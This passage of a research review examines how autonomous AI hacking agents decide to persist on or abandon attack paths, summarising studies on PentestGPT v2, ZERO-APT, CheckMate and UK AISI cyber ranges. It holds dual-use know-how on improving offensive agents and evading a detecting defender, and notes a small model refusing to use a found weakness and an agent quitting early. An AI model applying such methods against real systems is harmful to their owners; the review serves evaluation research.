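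The scaffolds also performed more alike with the newer model. They completed between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 9. Deng and colleagues report a larger drop, from 44% to 22.5%, because they divide the gap by the weakest scaffold's score. They report a similar narrowing on the practice machines, from a range of 4–6 machines to 7–8, but this leaves out Cochise, which stayed at four.

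Their explanation is that older scaffolds mostly compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as short context windows and poor knowledge of tools. They describe judging which paths are worth pursuing as a problem largely independent of the model, and they don't expect better models to solve it. But they don't report the causes of failure separately for each model, so readers can't check whether GPT-5 committed to a bad path less often than GPT-4o did.

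### How completion can rise without better judgement

The invented agent from earlier, which drops the web application for good after one failure and spends its other nine tries on the file share, succeeded in 42% of its runs.

Now suppose a new model is twice as skilled, so each try on a viable path works 60% of the time instead of 30%. It still leaves the application after one failure, although it should wait for two. The agent now succeeds in 55% of its runs, even though its rule for switching is no less crude.

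Better judgement can also have little effect on completion. At the original level of skill, switching perfectly instead of never leaving the application adds only six points to the success rate. The gains from thinking on the web challenges were at least that large in all but one combination. Completion rates alone therefore can't show whether those gains came from better switching, better commands or both.

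Completion rates also become less useful as agents approach the maximum score. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Cochise*, warn that GOAD leaves little room to measure further progress, since both newer models they tested took over all three domains in three of five runs. Two agents could take over the network even if one wasted far more time on dead ends.

### Early switching and long deliberation outside hacking

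Reasoning models face a similar decision when they solve mathematics problems. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that open reasoning models often switched to another line of thought before following a promising one through, and that frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. Some of the switching was probably premature, because accuracy improved without retraining when the researchers made the models less likely to produce words that signal a change of approach. The association alone would not show this, since hard problems could cause both frequent switching and wrong answers.

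Reasoning models can also think for too long. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) examined about 4,000 runs of coding agents and scored how much each agent relied on its own reasoning instead of acting and checking the results. Agents with higher scores solved fewer tasks, and reasoning models tended to score higher than chat models. Some agents ended a task because of an outcome they had predicted, without testing the prediction.

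A hacking agent that did this might reject a workable exploit without running it. Cochise did so because the version numbers didn't match, but nobody compared Cochise with a chat model in that test.

Harder tasks may also make reasoning models less flexible. An analysis of more than 170,000 reasoning traces from open models, described by The Decoder, found that the models fell back on simple default strategies as tasks became harder. The researchers also criticize most tests for checking only the final answer. Completion rates in hacking have the same limitation.

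None of this shows how reasoning models choose between attacks. A hacking agent gets new evidence from each command, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't change while the model thinks about it. Switching between ideas is also different from switching between actions. An agent might consider five attacks in its reasoning and then run the same failed one again, or reject four bad ideas before it tries anything.

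### The case for better judgement and the case against it

The best evidence that reasoning models judge better comes from two of the Happe and Cito configurations, in which GPT-4o ran the commands but the planner differed. The agent took over accounts in one run out of six when GPT-4o also did the planning, and in all six when o1 did. Since the same model ran the commands, the improvement must come from what o1 noticed and the instructions it gave GPT-4o.

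In one run, the o1 pairing correctly persisted after a failure that could have looked like a dead end. The agent had captured an account's scrambled password, but two cracking programs could not load it. The planner noted that both had reported format problems and had the executor capture the password again in a format they could read. The agent then cracked it and gained a working account.

Across the six runs of the o1 pairing, one of the two programs failed in 94% of its uses because its input was invalid or in the wrong format. These failures were evidence about the agent's setup rather than the strength of the passwords, but an agent that only counted failures might have given up on cracking altogether.

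GPT-4o made the opposite mistake when it was the planner. It tried an attack that requires a working account before it had one, so the attack was a dead end at that point. Happe and Cito give this as an example of an error that models sometimes make, but they don't compare how often each model made it.

But o1 was a better planner in ways that have little to do with dead ends. In one run, GPT-4o left a captured password out of its summary, and o1 found it in the full command history. GPT-4o's plans included slow tasks, such as listening to network traffic, that used up much of the two hours. o1 also sometimes told the executor how to write the command, so part of the improvement may come from better commands.

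The argument against reasoning models judging dead ends better is that they still get stuck. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the two agents that stalled on single commands, Codex and Gemini Code Assist, both ran on reasoning models. The newer PentestGPT was also running on a reasoning model when it kept returning to the same two services in the tests by Lovelace and colleagues. These cases show that reasoning doesn't prevent fixation, though chat models might have done worse on the same targets.

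Thinking models still benefit from outside help in choosing a path. When Deng and colleagues added their difficulty-based planner to GPT-5.2 with thinking on, completion of the web challenges rose from 68% to 77%. This suggests that the model could not reliably tell which paths were worth pursuing, although the planner also organises the search into a tree, which may account for part of the gain.

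A chat model may be better at judging dead ends than its behaviour suggests. In a pilot study on 50 records of attacks on GOAD, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate how many steps remained on each path. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.2 steps, a large error when a whole attack takes five to ten. But it ranked the paths fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect ranking). An agent running on GPT-4o could therefore stay too long on a path partly because its scaffold never prompts it to compare that path with the others. Deng and colleagues don't report the same test for a reasoning model.

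A direct test would give a chat model and a reasoning model the same record of an unfinished attack and ask each for the next task. Experts who had seen only that record could then judge whether the agent should continue its current approach or switch. This would separate the decision from the skill needed to carry it out, since a model can be better at one than the other. Ethiack's *Strategy is Key*, a comparison of 2026 models, sharply distinguishes good strategists from good executors for this reason.

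Researchers could test this using the logs that Happe and Cito released from their 2026 runs. The logs contain the exact prompt behind every choice of task, so researchers could send those prompts to other models without rebuilding the network. They could also count how many tasks each agent spent on a path after its last useful result.

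## Experiments with methods that make agents change course

The simplest way to stop an agent from repeating itself is to limit how many times it may try something. Lovelace and colleagues allowed two or four attempts at any one task, and Erdem's scaffold intervened after three replies that began alike. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) sets a retry limit for each step, after which the agent skips that step.

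### Fixed limits and unreliable exploits

Fixed retry limits work well against exact loops but badly for attacks that depend on chance. If an exploit succeeds in one try out of ten against a vulnerable machine, an agent limited to three tries will give up on 73% of vulnerable machines. It would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of getting in.

A rule that stops the agent when an error repeats has the same weakness, since an exploit that fails by chance will often produce the same error each time. The rule also fails when the target needs time to respond. In the run where GPT-4-Turbo altered a script that the machine ran every minute, the first attempts failed only because the machine had not yet run the new version. Stopping on the repeated error would have kept the agent from correcting its mistake.

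Raising the limit to 29 would give the unreliable exploit enough attempts to work, but it would also let an agent send 29 requests to a page that doesn't exist, so no single limit suits both cases.

Intentest, the agent introduced in *Staying on the Attack Path*, limits the time spent on each exploration task instead of the number of attempts. After 180 seconds, the scaffold prompts the model to stop probing and gives it another 90 seconds to record any partial findings. The agent can still abandon a task too soon, but it keeps the findings it recorded.

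### How PentestGPT v2 scores difficulty

PentestGPT v2, the redesigned agent that Deng and colleagues built, estimates the difficulty of each path as it goes. It keeps its paths in a tree stored outside the model's context. The tree contains facts the agent has observed, attacks it might try, and attacks it has already tried. At each step the agent picks a point in the tree and calculates a Task Difficulty Index, or TDI:

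$$\text{TDI} = 0.3H + 0.3(1-E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1-S)$$

All four variables run from 0 to 1, and a higher TDI means a harder path.

| Variable | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| H | Steps remaining | The model estimates the steps left on each open path, and the scaffold rescales the estimates so that the shortest path gets 0 and the longest gets 1 |
| E | Strength of the evidence | The average score of the findings along the path: 0.3 for a guess, 0.5 for a plausible weakness, 0.8 for a confirmed one with an available exploit, 1 for working credentials or access |
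| C | Context load | The share of the context window in use |
| S | Past success | The smoothed share of attempts on the path that succeeded |

Deng and colleagues use Laplace smoothing, which prevents one early failure from reducing S to zero. They give no formula, but the usual version adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so S would be 0.5 before the first attempt, 0.2 after three failures and 0.143 after five.

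If the TDI is below 0.3, the agent attacks. If it is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. Between those values, the model receives the scores and chooses one of the two actions. If the TDI is still above 0.8 after a minimum number of attempts, the agent prunes the path. The paper's text sets that minimum at three, but its algorithm requires more than three.

Deng and colleagues tuned the weights and thresholds on 30 GPT-4o runs against retired practice machines. The exact weights mattered little, since the agent completed 71.2% of the subtasks with four equal weights and 73.8% with the chosen ones.

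### A worked example

Suppose the invented agent has tried three passwords on the staff login page. The page exists but shows no sign of a weakness, so E is 0.3. The model estimates that this path will take longer than most, so H is 0.8. The context window is half full. After two more failures, the login page is the longest open path and the window is 70% full.

| Part of the TDI | After three failures | After five failures |
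|---|---|---|
| Steps remaining, 0.3H | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Weak evidence, 0.3(1−E) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Context load, 0.2C | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Past failures, 0.2(1−S) | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| **TDI** | **0.71** | **0.82** |

At 0.71 the agent stops guessing and gathers information, perhaps by looking for valid usernames. At 0.82 it prunes the login page.

The two extra failures add only about 0.01 to the TDI, while the longer estimate adds 0.06 and the fuller context adds 0.04. If the context were still half full, the TDI would be 0.78 and the agent would keep the login page open. So a fuller context alone can determine whether the agent drops a path, even though the context may have filled up only because a tool printed a long listing.

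Models are less accurate when their context window is fuller, so a high context load does make a path harder for the agent at that moment. But it is a better reason to shorten the context than to drop the path. PentestGPT v2 does both, and starts compressing its context as the window approaches 40% full.

The formula gives repeated failure little weight. Because S starts at 0.5, even endless failures can add only 0.1 to the TDI. The estimate of remaining steps can add 0.3, and it is rescaled across the open paths. If the agent has two open paths and expects them to take five and six steps, their rescaled values are 0 and 1. That one-step difference adds the full 0.3 to the longer path's TDI, although GPT-4o's estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average.

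Pruning also depends heavily on how full the context is. The lowest evidence score is 0.3, so weak evidence adds at most 0.21. Even on the longest path, and however many attempts have failed, the TDI passes 0.8 only if the context is more than 45% full. If compression always kept the context below 40%, the agent could never prune a path. In tests on 13 practice machines it pruned 4.2 paths per machine, so either its context was often more than 40% full or the software departs from the published formula.

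### Choosing and reopening paths

The TDI also affects which path the agent works on next. The agent gives each candidate a score and picks the highest:

$$\text{score} = \text{promise} + \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}} - 0.5 \times \text{TDI}$$

Here $N$ is the total number of actions the agent has taken and $n$ is the number it has spent on this path. The promise starts as the model's estimate of the chance of success. After each action, the scaffold mixes 70% of the old promise with 30% of a value for the outcome, which is 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success and 0.1 for failure. The square-root term is a bonus for paths the agent has seldom tried. It comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard rule for bandit problems.

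Suppose the agent has taken six actions, including three failed password attempts at the login page and one look at the file share. The failures have cut the login page's promise from 0.4 to 0.20. With a TDI of 0.71, the page scores 0.94. The file share has a promise of 0.3 and a TDI of 0.5, and it scores 1.94, so the agent switches to it.

The bonus for fewer tries contributes 0.80 of that 1.00 gap, and promise and difficulty contribute about 0.1 each. The agent would therefore switch here even without a difficulty estimate.

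The agent can return to a path it has pruned. For each one, it keeps a summary of the findings, the TDI at the time and suggested next steps, which it can use if new credentials reopen the path. New credentials are the only trigger that Deng and colleagues describe, so a path that the agent dropped because of bad luck or a wrong setting would stay closed.

The tuning runs include a rare side-by-side measurement of leaving too soon and staying too long:

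| Rule for pruning | Paths wrongly pruned | Attempts wasted on hopeless paths | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDI above 0.7, at least 2 attempts | 8.4% | 2.1 | 71.2% |
| TDI above 0.7, at least 3 attempts | 5.2% | 3.4 | 72.4% |
| TDI above 0.8, at least 3 attempts | 2.8% | 4.1 | 73.8% |
| TDI above 0.8, at least 4 attempts | 1.9% | 5.8 | 73.2% |
| TDI above 0.9, at least 3 attempts | 1.2% | 6.9 | 72.1% |

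Moving from the strictest to the most patient setting cut wrong prunings by a factor of seven but more than tripled wasted attempts. Completion changed by less than three points, so finding the best threshold would have helped the agent little. These practice machines presumably contained few attacks that need dozens of tries, and a target with more of them would favour a more patient setting.

### Whether difficulty estimation made the difference

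Deng and colleagues tested the parts of PentestGPT v2 by adding them one at a time to a basic agent running on GPT-5.2 with thinking on.

| Version | Web challenges completed | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD hosts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With difficulty scores and tree search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

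Better tools helped most on the short web challenges and did not help on GOAD, where adding the planner gained the agent one host and adding the memory gained it another. This fits the view that long attacks fail because agents plan poorly and forget, although one host is a small difference.

The third version adds difficulty estimation and tree search at once, so the experiment does not separate their effects. A plain tree search would already give the agent a record of its open paths and a bonus for neglected ones. To isolate the TDI's effect, researchers would have to run the same tree search without it.

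In tuning runs by Deng and colleagues, removing the difficulty penalty from the score that selects paths lowered subtask completion from 73.8% to 68.4% and the agent's backtracking rate from 34% to 12%. The penalty therefore had more influence in practice than the worked example suggests. Doubling the penalty raised backtracking to 51% but lowered completion to 69.8%, which suggests that the agent then switched too readily.

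This separation is only partial, because the agent without the penalty still used the TDI to choose between attacking and scouting and to decide what to prune. The researchers also chose the penalty because it did best on these runs, so the results slightly overstate its benefit.

The paper reports elsewhere that difficulty assessment cut failures of planning and memory from 58% to 27% and left capability gaps unchanged. These percentages make sense if both are shares of the original failures and 31 of every 100 of those became successes. The 27% can't be a share of the remaining failures, because it and the original 42% for capability gaps don't add up to 100%. The paper doesn't describe the experiment behind these figures, so it is unclear whether the agent also had the tree search.

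The best evidence that PentestGPT v2 changes course differently is its search behaviour on the 13 practice machines. It switched after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT, and made 2.6 successful switches per machine, up from 0.4. It also explored an average of 7.8 paths per machine and pruned more than half of them.

These figures indicate less fixation, but they don't show whether the agent looped less, because nobody counted repeated commands. They also compare two complete systems, so the new version's tools and memory may have produced many of the successful switches. An agent can only switch successfully if it can carry out the next attack.

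On the web challenges, PentestGPT v2 made a median of 12 model calls per task, compared with an average of 15.6 for the older agents. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to better tool interfaces. But on GOAD it made 18% more calls, because it explored more.

### Falafel and PlayerTwo

The new agent also began by trying to crack the passwords on Falafel, the practice machine where the original PentestGPT had made 47 failed attempts to do so. Its failures raised the TDI, which led it to look for other ways past the login. It then searched its knowledge base for the unusual format of the administrator's scrambled password and found documentation of a flaw in how the website's programming language compares such values. It used the flaw to log in without knowing the password.

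The rising TDI explains why the agent stopped cracking, but the knowledge base gave it a better approach to try. Without that documentation, an agent with the same difficulty scores might have stopped cracking and found nothing else that worked. The memory also helped by preserving the credentials that the agent collected on its way to full control.

PlayerTwo was the only one of the 13 machines that PentestGPT v2 failed to break into. The way in was through a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service and planned to fuzz it by sending it unusual inputs and watching how it reacted. But it pruned the path it needed after three unsuccessful attempts.

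Three failures are weak evidence against fuzzing, which often takes very many inputs. Under the published formula, three failures can push the TDI above 0.8 only if the context is more than 65% full, even with the longest path and the weakest evidence. The agent may therefore have abandoned the route it needed partly because of how full its context was.

Deng and colleagues call the pruning correct by the design's own logic and conclude that the TDI cannot distinguish a difficult path from a novel one. The model estimates many more steps for an unfamiliar protocol, and the first failures lower S, so a novel path looks like a difficult one. Like the fixed limit, PentestGPT v2's formula also doesn't account for how often a working attack should fail. Three misses with an exploit that needs thousands of tries count as much as three misses with a reliable one.

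Four of the nine web challenges that the agent failed needed a long series of timed requests to extract data piece by piece. An agent that leaves slow paths early would probably do badly on these, though Deng and colleagues don't say whether this agent pruned those paths.

### Reflection and shorter histories in small models

Other researchers have left the choice of path to the model and tried to help it learn more from each result. Probst, Happe and Cito (2026), in *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, worked with models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They found in the records of earlier runs that a few commands made up most of a run. The models also repeated commands after the output had revealed something they could exploit.

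The researchers tried five additions to the agent:

- **Reflection** has the model analyse the latest output before it chooses another command.
- **History compression** keeps every past command but only the most recent output.
- **Step-by-step reasoning** has the model extract the important facts and reason from them.
- **Retrieval** looks up documentation that matches the latest output.
- **A checklist** lists common weaknesses and the commands that reveal them.

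They tested all the combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 12 Linux machines as Happe and colleagues. This full-factorial test shows what each addition does alone and together with the others. There were 24 distinct combinations, because retrieved documents reach the model only through the reflection step. Each combination had three runs of up to 40 rounds per machine, and a machine counted as solved if any run succeeded.

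| Additions | Machines solved (of 12) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Checklist | 2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 5 |
| History compression | 6 |
| Reflection | 6 |
| Reflection and retrieval | 7 |
| Reflection, reasoning and retrieval | 8 |

Reflection and history compression look equally good in this table, but reflection was more consistent. In the study's run-by-run results, the agent with reflection succeeded in 15 of 36 runs, compared with nine for the agent with history compression. Every combination that included reflection solved between five and eight machines. The benefits of the additions didn't simply add up, however. Adding history compression to the best combination lowered its total from eight machines to seven, though that difference could easily be chance.

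History compression should reduce exact repetition, since the agent can always see what it has run. Probst and colleagues report that the additions resolved the original failures, including repetition. But they measured only whether the agent succeeded and in which round, so the experiment shows that it broke in more often, not whether it repeated itself less.

The full-factorial test also provides little evidence about choosing between paths, because the agent received a hint about each machine that pointed to the part of the system with the weakness. The agent therefore already knew roughly where to attack and mainly needed help turning that knowledge into working commands. Without hints, the additions raised the same model's result from one machine to only two.

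Some of the help led models into new dead ends. On one machine, the hint mentioned a periodic backup script, and all the models searched for a file literally named "backup". On another, Llama found a weakness in the programs it could run as an administrator, then refused to use it because the hint described them as "bad". Retrieved documents led models to run tools that the target didn't have. Even with help, models still fixated on the wrong programs. On one machine, they listed the program that would have given them root access but kept working on others that could not.

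### Adaptive planning and monitoring

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested remedies on AutoAttacker, PenHeal and the original PentestGPT, three agents that are each made of several cooperating parts. One remedy, adaptive planning, lets an agent reorder its subgoals and revise its plan after a partial failure. Another, real-time monitoring, checks the network for changes while the agent works. The researchers measured the share of subtasks each agent completed.

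| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Shared memory | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
| Structured messages between parts | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| Skipping redundant actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Adaptive planning | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Real-time monitoring | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Adaptive planning brought the largest gain for two of the three agents. Monitoring added five points to each. That gain came from attacks that intercept live traffic, which none of the agents could carry out before, so it is not evidence that monitoring helps an agent notice a dead end.

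For each of the three agents, the original score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%, which would be very unlikely if each remedy had been tested separately. Either the researchers added the remedies one after another until the agent completed every subtask, or they divided the failed subtasks among the remedies that seemed to address them. In both cases, the size of each gain depends partly on how the researchers divided credit among the remedies, so AutoAttacker's 27.1-point gain is weaker evidence for adaptive planning than it appears.

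Huang and colleagues attribute 68% of looping cases to prompts with no explicit stopping condition, 22% to information not being shared between parts of the agent, and 10% to a tendency to repeat safe steps. The category also includes runs that ended too early, so these percentages don't describe loops alone. If they are roughly right, a clear stopping condition would be a simple remedy. Skipping redundant actions targets repetition most directly, but the researchers report only higher completion and didn't count loops before and after any of the changes.

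### Moving the plan outside the model

Classical planning, an older branch of AI, describes each action by what it requires and what it changes. Wang and colleagues built their planning system, CheckMate, on this idea. Once a scan has identified an application, for instance, every attack that requires that application becomes available. The planner lists the available actions, a language model picks one, and an agent carries it out. The system then translates the result into new facts and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or has explored every possible action.

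Wang and colleagues compared CheckMate with Claude Code, using the same model for both, on 20 targets that both could break into. CheckMate cost 53% less and took 54% less time. Neither agent could look efficient by giving up early on hard targets, which is a problem with most measurements of wasted effort. CheckMate also varied less from run to run. In the stability test, it succeeded in all three attempts on every target, while Claude Code did so on 75% of targets.

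CheckMate's saving could have come from better commands rather than better decisions, because it has ready-made templates for specialised tools. A further test makes this somewhat less likely. The researchers gave Claude Code a searchable database of more than 14,000 such tools and, in another version, had it keep a structured plan and update it after every command. CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest. But the database held only descriptions, and Claude Code had to write the commands itself, so the templates may still explain part of the gap.

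According to Wang and colleagues, the planner avoids repeating actions and jumping between directions. They don't measure how often either agent repeated itself, so less repetition is only one plausible reason for the reduction in time and money spent per success. A planner that never repeats an action would handle unreliable exploits badly, unless the agent that carries out the action retries it within the same step.

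Intentest also stores its progress in a graph outside the model. Each verified fact is a point in the graph, and the agent may pursue a new idea only if it follows from facts already there. A separate module searches a library of past attacks for similar situations and suggests what to do next.

The researchers in *Staying on the Attack Path* switched off the suggestions and ran the agent again on the same challenges. Both versions solved the same ones, which allows a direct comparison of effort:

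| Difficulty | Rounds per solved challenge, without suggestions | With suggestions | Rounds per failed challenge, without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 5 | – | – |
| Medium | 10.8 | 7.2 | 37 | 40 |
| Hard | 18.3 | 9.4 | 29.3 | 31.7 |

On solved challenges, the suggestions cut the number of rounds by a third at medium difficulty and by nearly half at hard difficulty. Failed runs became slightly longer, so the suggestions didn't seem to help the agent recognise challenges it couldn't solve. But the success rates imply only four failures among 34 challenges, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

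In one medium challenge, the target had a firewall that reliably detected attacks based on timing delays. Without suggestions, the agent got a few early results from such an attack, then spent many rounds adjusting it to get past the firewall before trying another technique. With suggestions, it saved rounds by moving to a workable technique much sooner, so it fixated less, at least in this run. The averages alone can't show how much of the saving came from leaving bad approaches earlier and how much from starting with better ones.

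The test doesn't measure the graph's effect, because both versions used it. The researchers argue that the graph determines which challenges the agent can solve. Their main evidence is that agents without a graph solved fewer, though they acknowledge that those agents differed in other ways too.

### Backtracking after outside feedback

Zheng and Zhu tested their agent, ZERO-APT, against a defender, a second language model that watched the target's system logs for signs of an attack. A third model judged each round. If it found the defender's evidence convincing, the attacker lost the results of that round and the actions involved went onto a forbidden list. The attacker's planner read the ruling and chose another approach for the next round. The planner also changed course within a round, up to three times, when no action in the library met the requirements of the current subgoal.

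In one run, the defender detected an attempt to gain higher privileges through a program built into Windows. The planner estimated that all the related methods had more than an 80% chance of detection, so it skipped them and chose a different kind of attack, which worked. Skipping them was sensible because whatever exposes one method is likely to expose similar ones.

Zheng and Zhu ran the full system and two reduced versions 100 times each:

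| Version | Successful attacks | Backtracks that led to a successful subgoal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79% | 66% | 3.96 |
| Without the action library | 48% | 31% | 5.18 |
| Single-layer agent without the judge's feedback | 42% | 19% | 6.22 |

The success rate of backtracks is more relevant here than the success rate of attacks because it measures what happened after the agent changed course. But it depends on both the decision to switch and the quality of the next attack. For example, removing the action library halved the rate, even though the planner could backtrack as before. The single-layer version lacked both the separate planner and the judge's rulings, as Zheng and Zhu acknowledge, so the absence of either could explain its drop in performance.

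The full system's lower number of rounds is not good evidence of less repetition, since failed runs tend to last longer anyway.

To test how agents handle dead ends, the researchers blocked the main path in one scenario before the attack began, so the agent had to find another. Against the weakest defender, ZERO-APT succeeded in 18 of 20 runs, Claude Code in 16 and the original PentestGPT in 12. Aurora, which writes its whole attack script in advance, succeeded in four, although it succeeded in all 80 runs of the other four scenarios against the same defender. Being able to change course at all clearly mattered, but the two-run difference between ZERO-APT and Claude Code could be luck.

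ZERO-APT also did much of its backtracking with help that real testers lack. When an attack was detected, the judge told it that the round had failed and why. Most of the agents in the transcripts got stuck because they had to work that out from an ambiguous error or no response at all.

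## Large networks, live systems and targets with planted false leads

Researchers tried most of these remedies on web challenges, single machines or small practice networks. A larger network gives an agent more wrong paths to follow, and a mistake can take hours to become apparent. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests new models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. In most ranges, the designers plant a chain of vulnerabilities that starts where the attacker first gains access to the network.

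### What a larger budget bought

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026 on The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, compared with five to ten for GOAD, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Since the three successful attempts account for 96 steps, the seven failed ones must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus's average.

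Each of these attempts had a budget of 100 million tokens, five times what Li and colleagues allowed in *MazeRunner*. Models kept progressing as they used more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises two further studies, in which larger budgets led to higher success rates and raising the limits changed how difficult a task agents could solve. A limit that looks generous may therefore stop agents that are still making progress.

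These gains don't show how much of the budget the agents wasted. Suppose ten attempts each use a final 50 million tokens, and one advances by ten steps while the other nine make no progress. The average rises by one step, although nine tenths of those tokens achieved nothing.

Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the sections with ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment. AISI doesn't describe what the model was doing when it got stuck. A newer version of the model later solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

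The Decoder points out that AISI's tests can't show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a plan over a long attack. A count of completed steps doesn't distinguish these causes, and Deng and colleagues had to read 200 failed runs to separate them.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Unlike a CTF, it was therefore not guaranteed to have a solution, so giving up might have been the right decision for an agent.

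The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced in December that two OpenAI models had broken in during every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the time and cost of a typical success:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
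| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range had automated security controls but no security team to detect the attack and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans a separate test in which models start outside the network.

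Without defenders, a failed attempt used up only time and tokens. On a monitored network, every attempt in a 15-hour run would also risk detection, as in Lohn's model. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so an agent had fewer unproductive paths to follow but also fewer ways to break in.

Even with these advantages, the Astra models must have persisted well, because half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took at least 42.6 hours. An agent that gave up easily or fell into a permanent loop could not have finished them. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them with experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen before in its ranges. Repairing a tool can waste effort, as when AutoPT's agent kept trying to fix an unnecessary scan, but the Astra models did reach their goal afterwards.

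It is unclear how much effort the agents wasted. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took three times as long and cost more than three times as much. The model, network and outcome were the same, so the difference isn't due to failed runs lasting longer because they continue to a limit. Dead ends could explain the extra hours, but so could a longer route or waiting for slow commands.

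Both Astra models had a perfect success rate, but GPT-6 Astra took almost three times as long as the newer model. This comparison also doesn't show why the times differed. The newer model may have left bad paths sooner, or it may have written better commands and run faster.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, although The Decoder says it nearly completed The Last Ones. AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. If so, some of its failures came from the limits of the test rather than an inability to find a path.

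Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* comes somewhat closer to measuring how models recover from a bad path. One of its tests, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry out a full attack, adapting its plan and recovering from failures along the way. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. But recovery is only one part of that score, and GPT-6 Astra also did better on Irregular's narrower tests, so greater skill could account for much of the increase.

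OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's highest rating. According to Thesis9, one criterion for this rating is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A model could meet that criterion after trying one approach or many, so the rating is not evidence that it makes decisions efficiently.

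### Agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents look for vulnerabilities in a large university's live computer science networks, which contain about 8,000 machines. They asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and scored each participant by the difficulty and severity of what they found. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent, ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

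A network like this contains no flag, so an agent has to decide when it has searched enough. The professionals submitted findings throughout their allotted time. The coding agent Codex reported that it was finished after less than 20 minutes, and the research agent CyAgent did so after just under two hours. Another agent, Incalmo, stalled during its first scans because its task list was too rigid, and it found nothing.

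Codex probably lost fewer points by stopping early than its short run suggests. With GPT-5, it scored 38.6 points to ARTEMIS's 53.2, so it earned nearly three quarters as many points in about a thirtieth of the time. Most of its findings were ones an automatic scanner would make, and another 20 minutes of the same approach might have added little. The researchers ran each combination only once, so the scores could also differ by chance.

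The other version of ARTEMIS, which combined several models, scored 95.2 and came second overall, so there was still much to find when Codex stopped.

ARTEMIS can work for so long because it divides a run into sessions. At the end of each session it summarises its progress, clears its context and continues from the summary. It also has a supervisor that starts a separate sub-agent whenever a scan finds something interesting, with as many as eight running at once. The supervisor can therefore try a new path without abandoning the current one, which a person usually can't do. One of the top professionals noted a vulnerable directory server but never went back to it, though other participants reported it.

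Even so, ARTEMIS sometimes left a machine too soon. On a web console for controlling Windows machines remotely, it found a minor flaw, submitted it and moved on. It missed a critical flaw in the same console that allowed an attacker to run commands, though 80% of the professionals found it. Lin and colleagues say ARTEMIS missed the flaw because it moved on too quickly and because it struggled with the console's graphical interface.

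To see whether ARTEMIS lacked the skill, Lin and colleagues gave it hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. They used five levels of hint for each, with up to two hours per trial. ARTEMIS found all four at least once, and it found the intended one in 8 of the 20 trials, including the console flaw in two. They conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a vulnerability than exploiting it.

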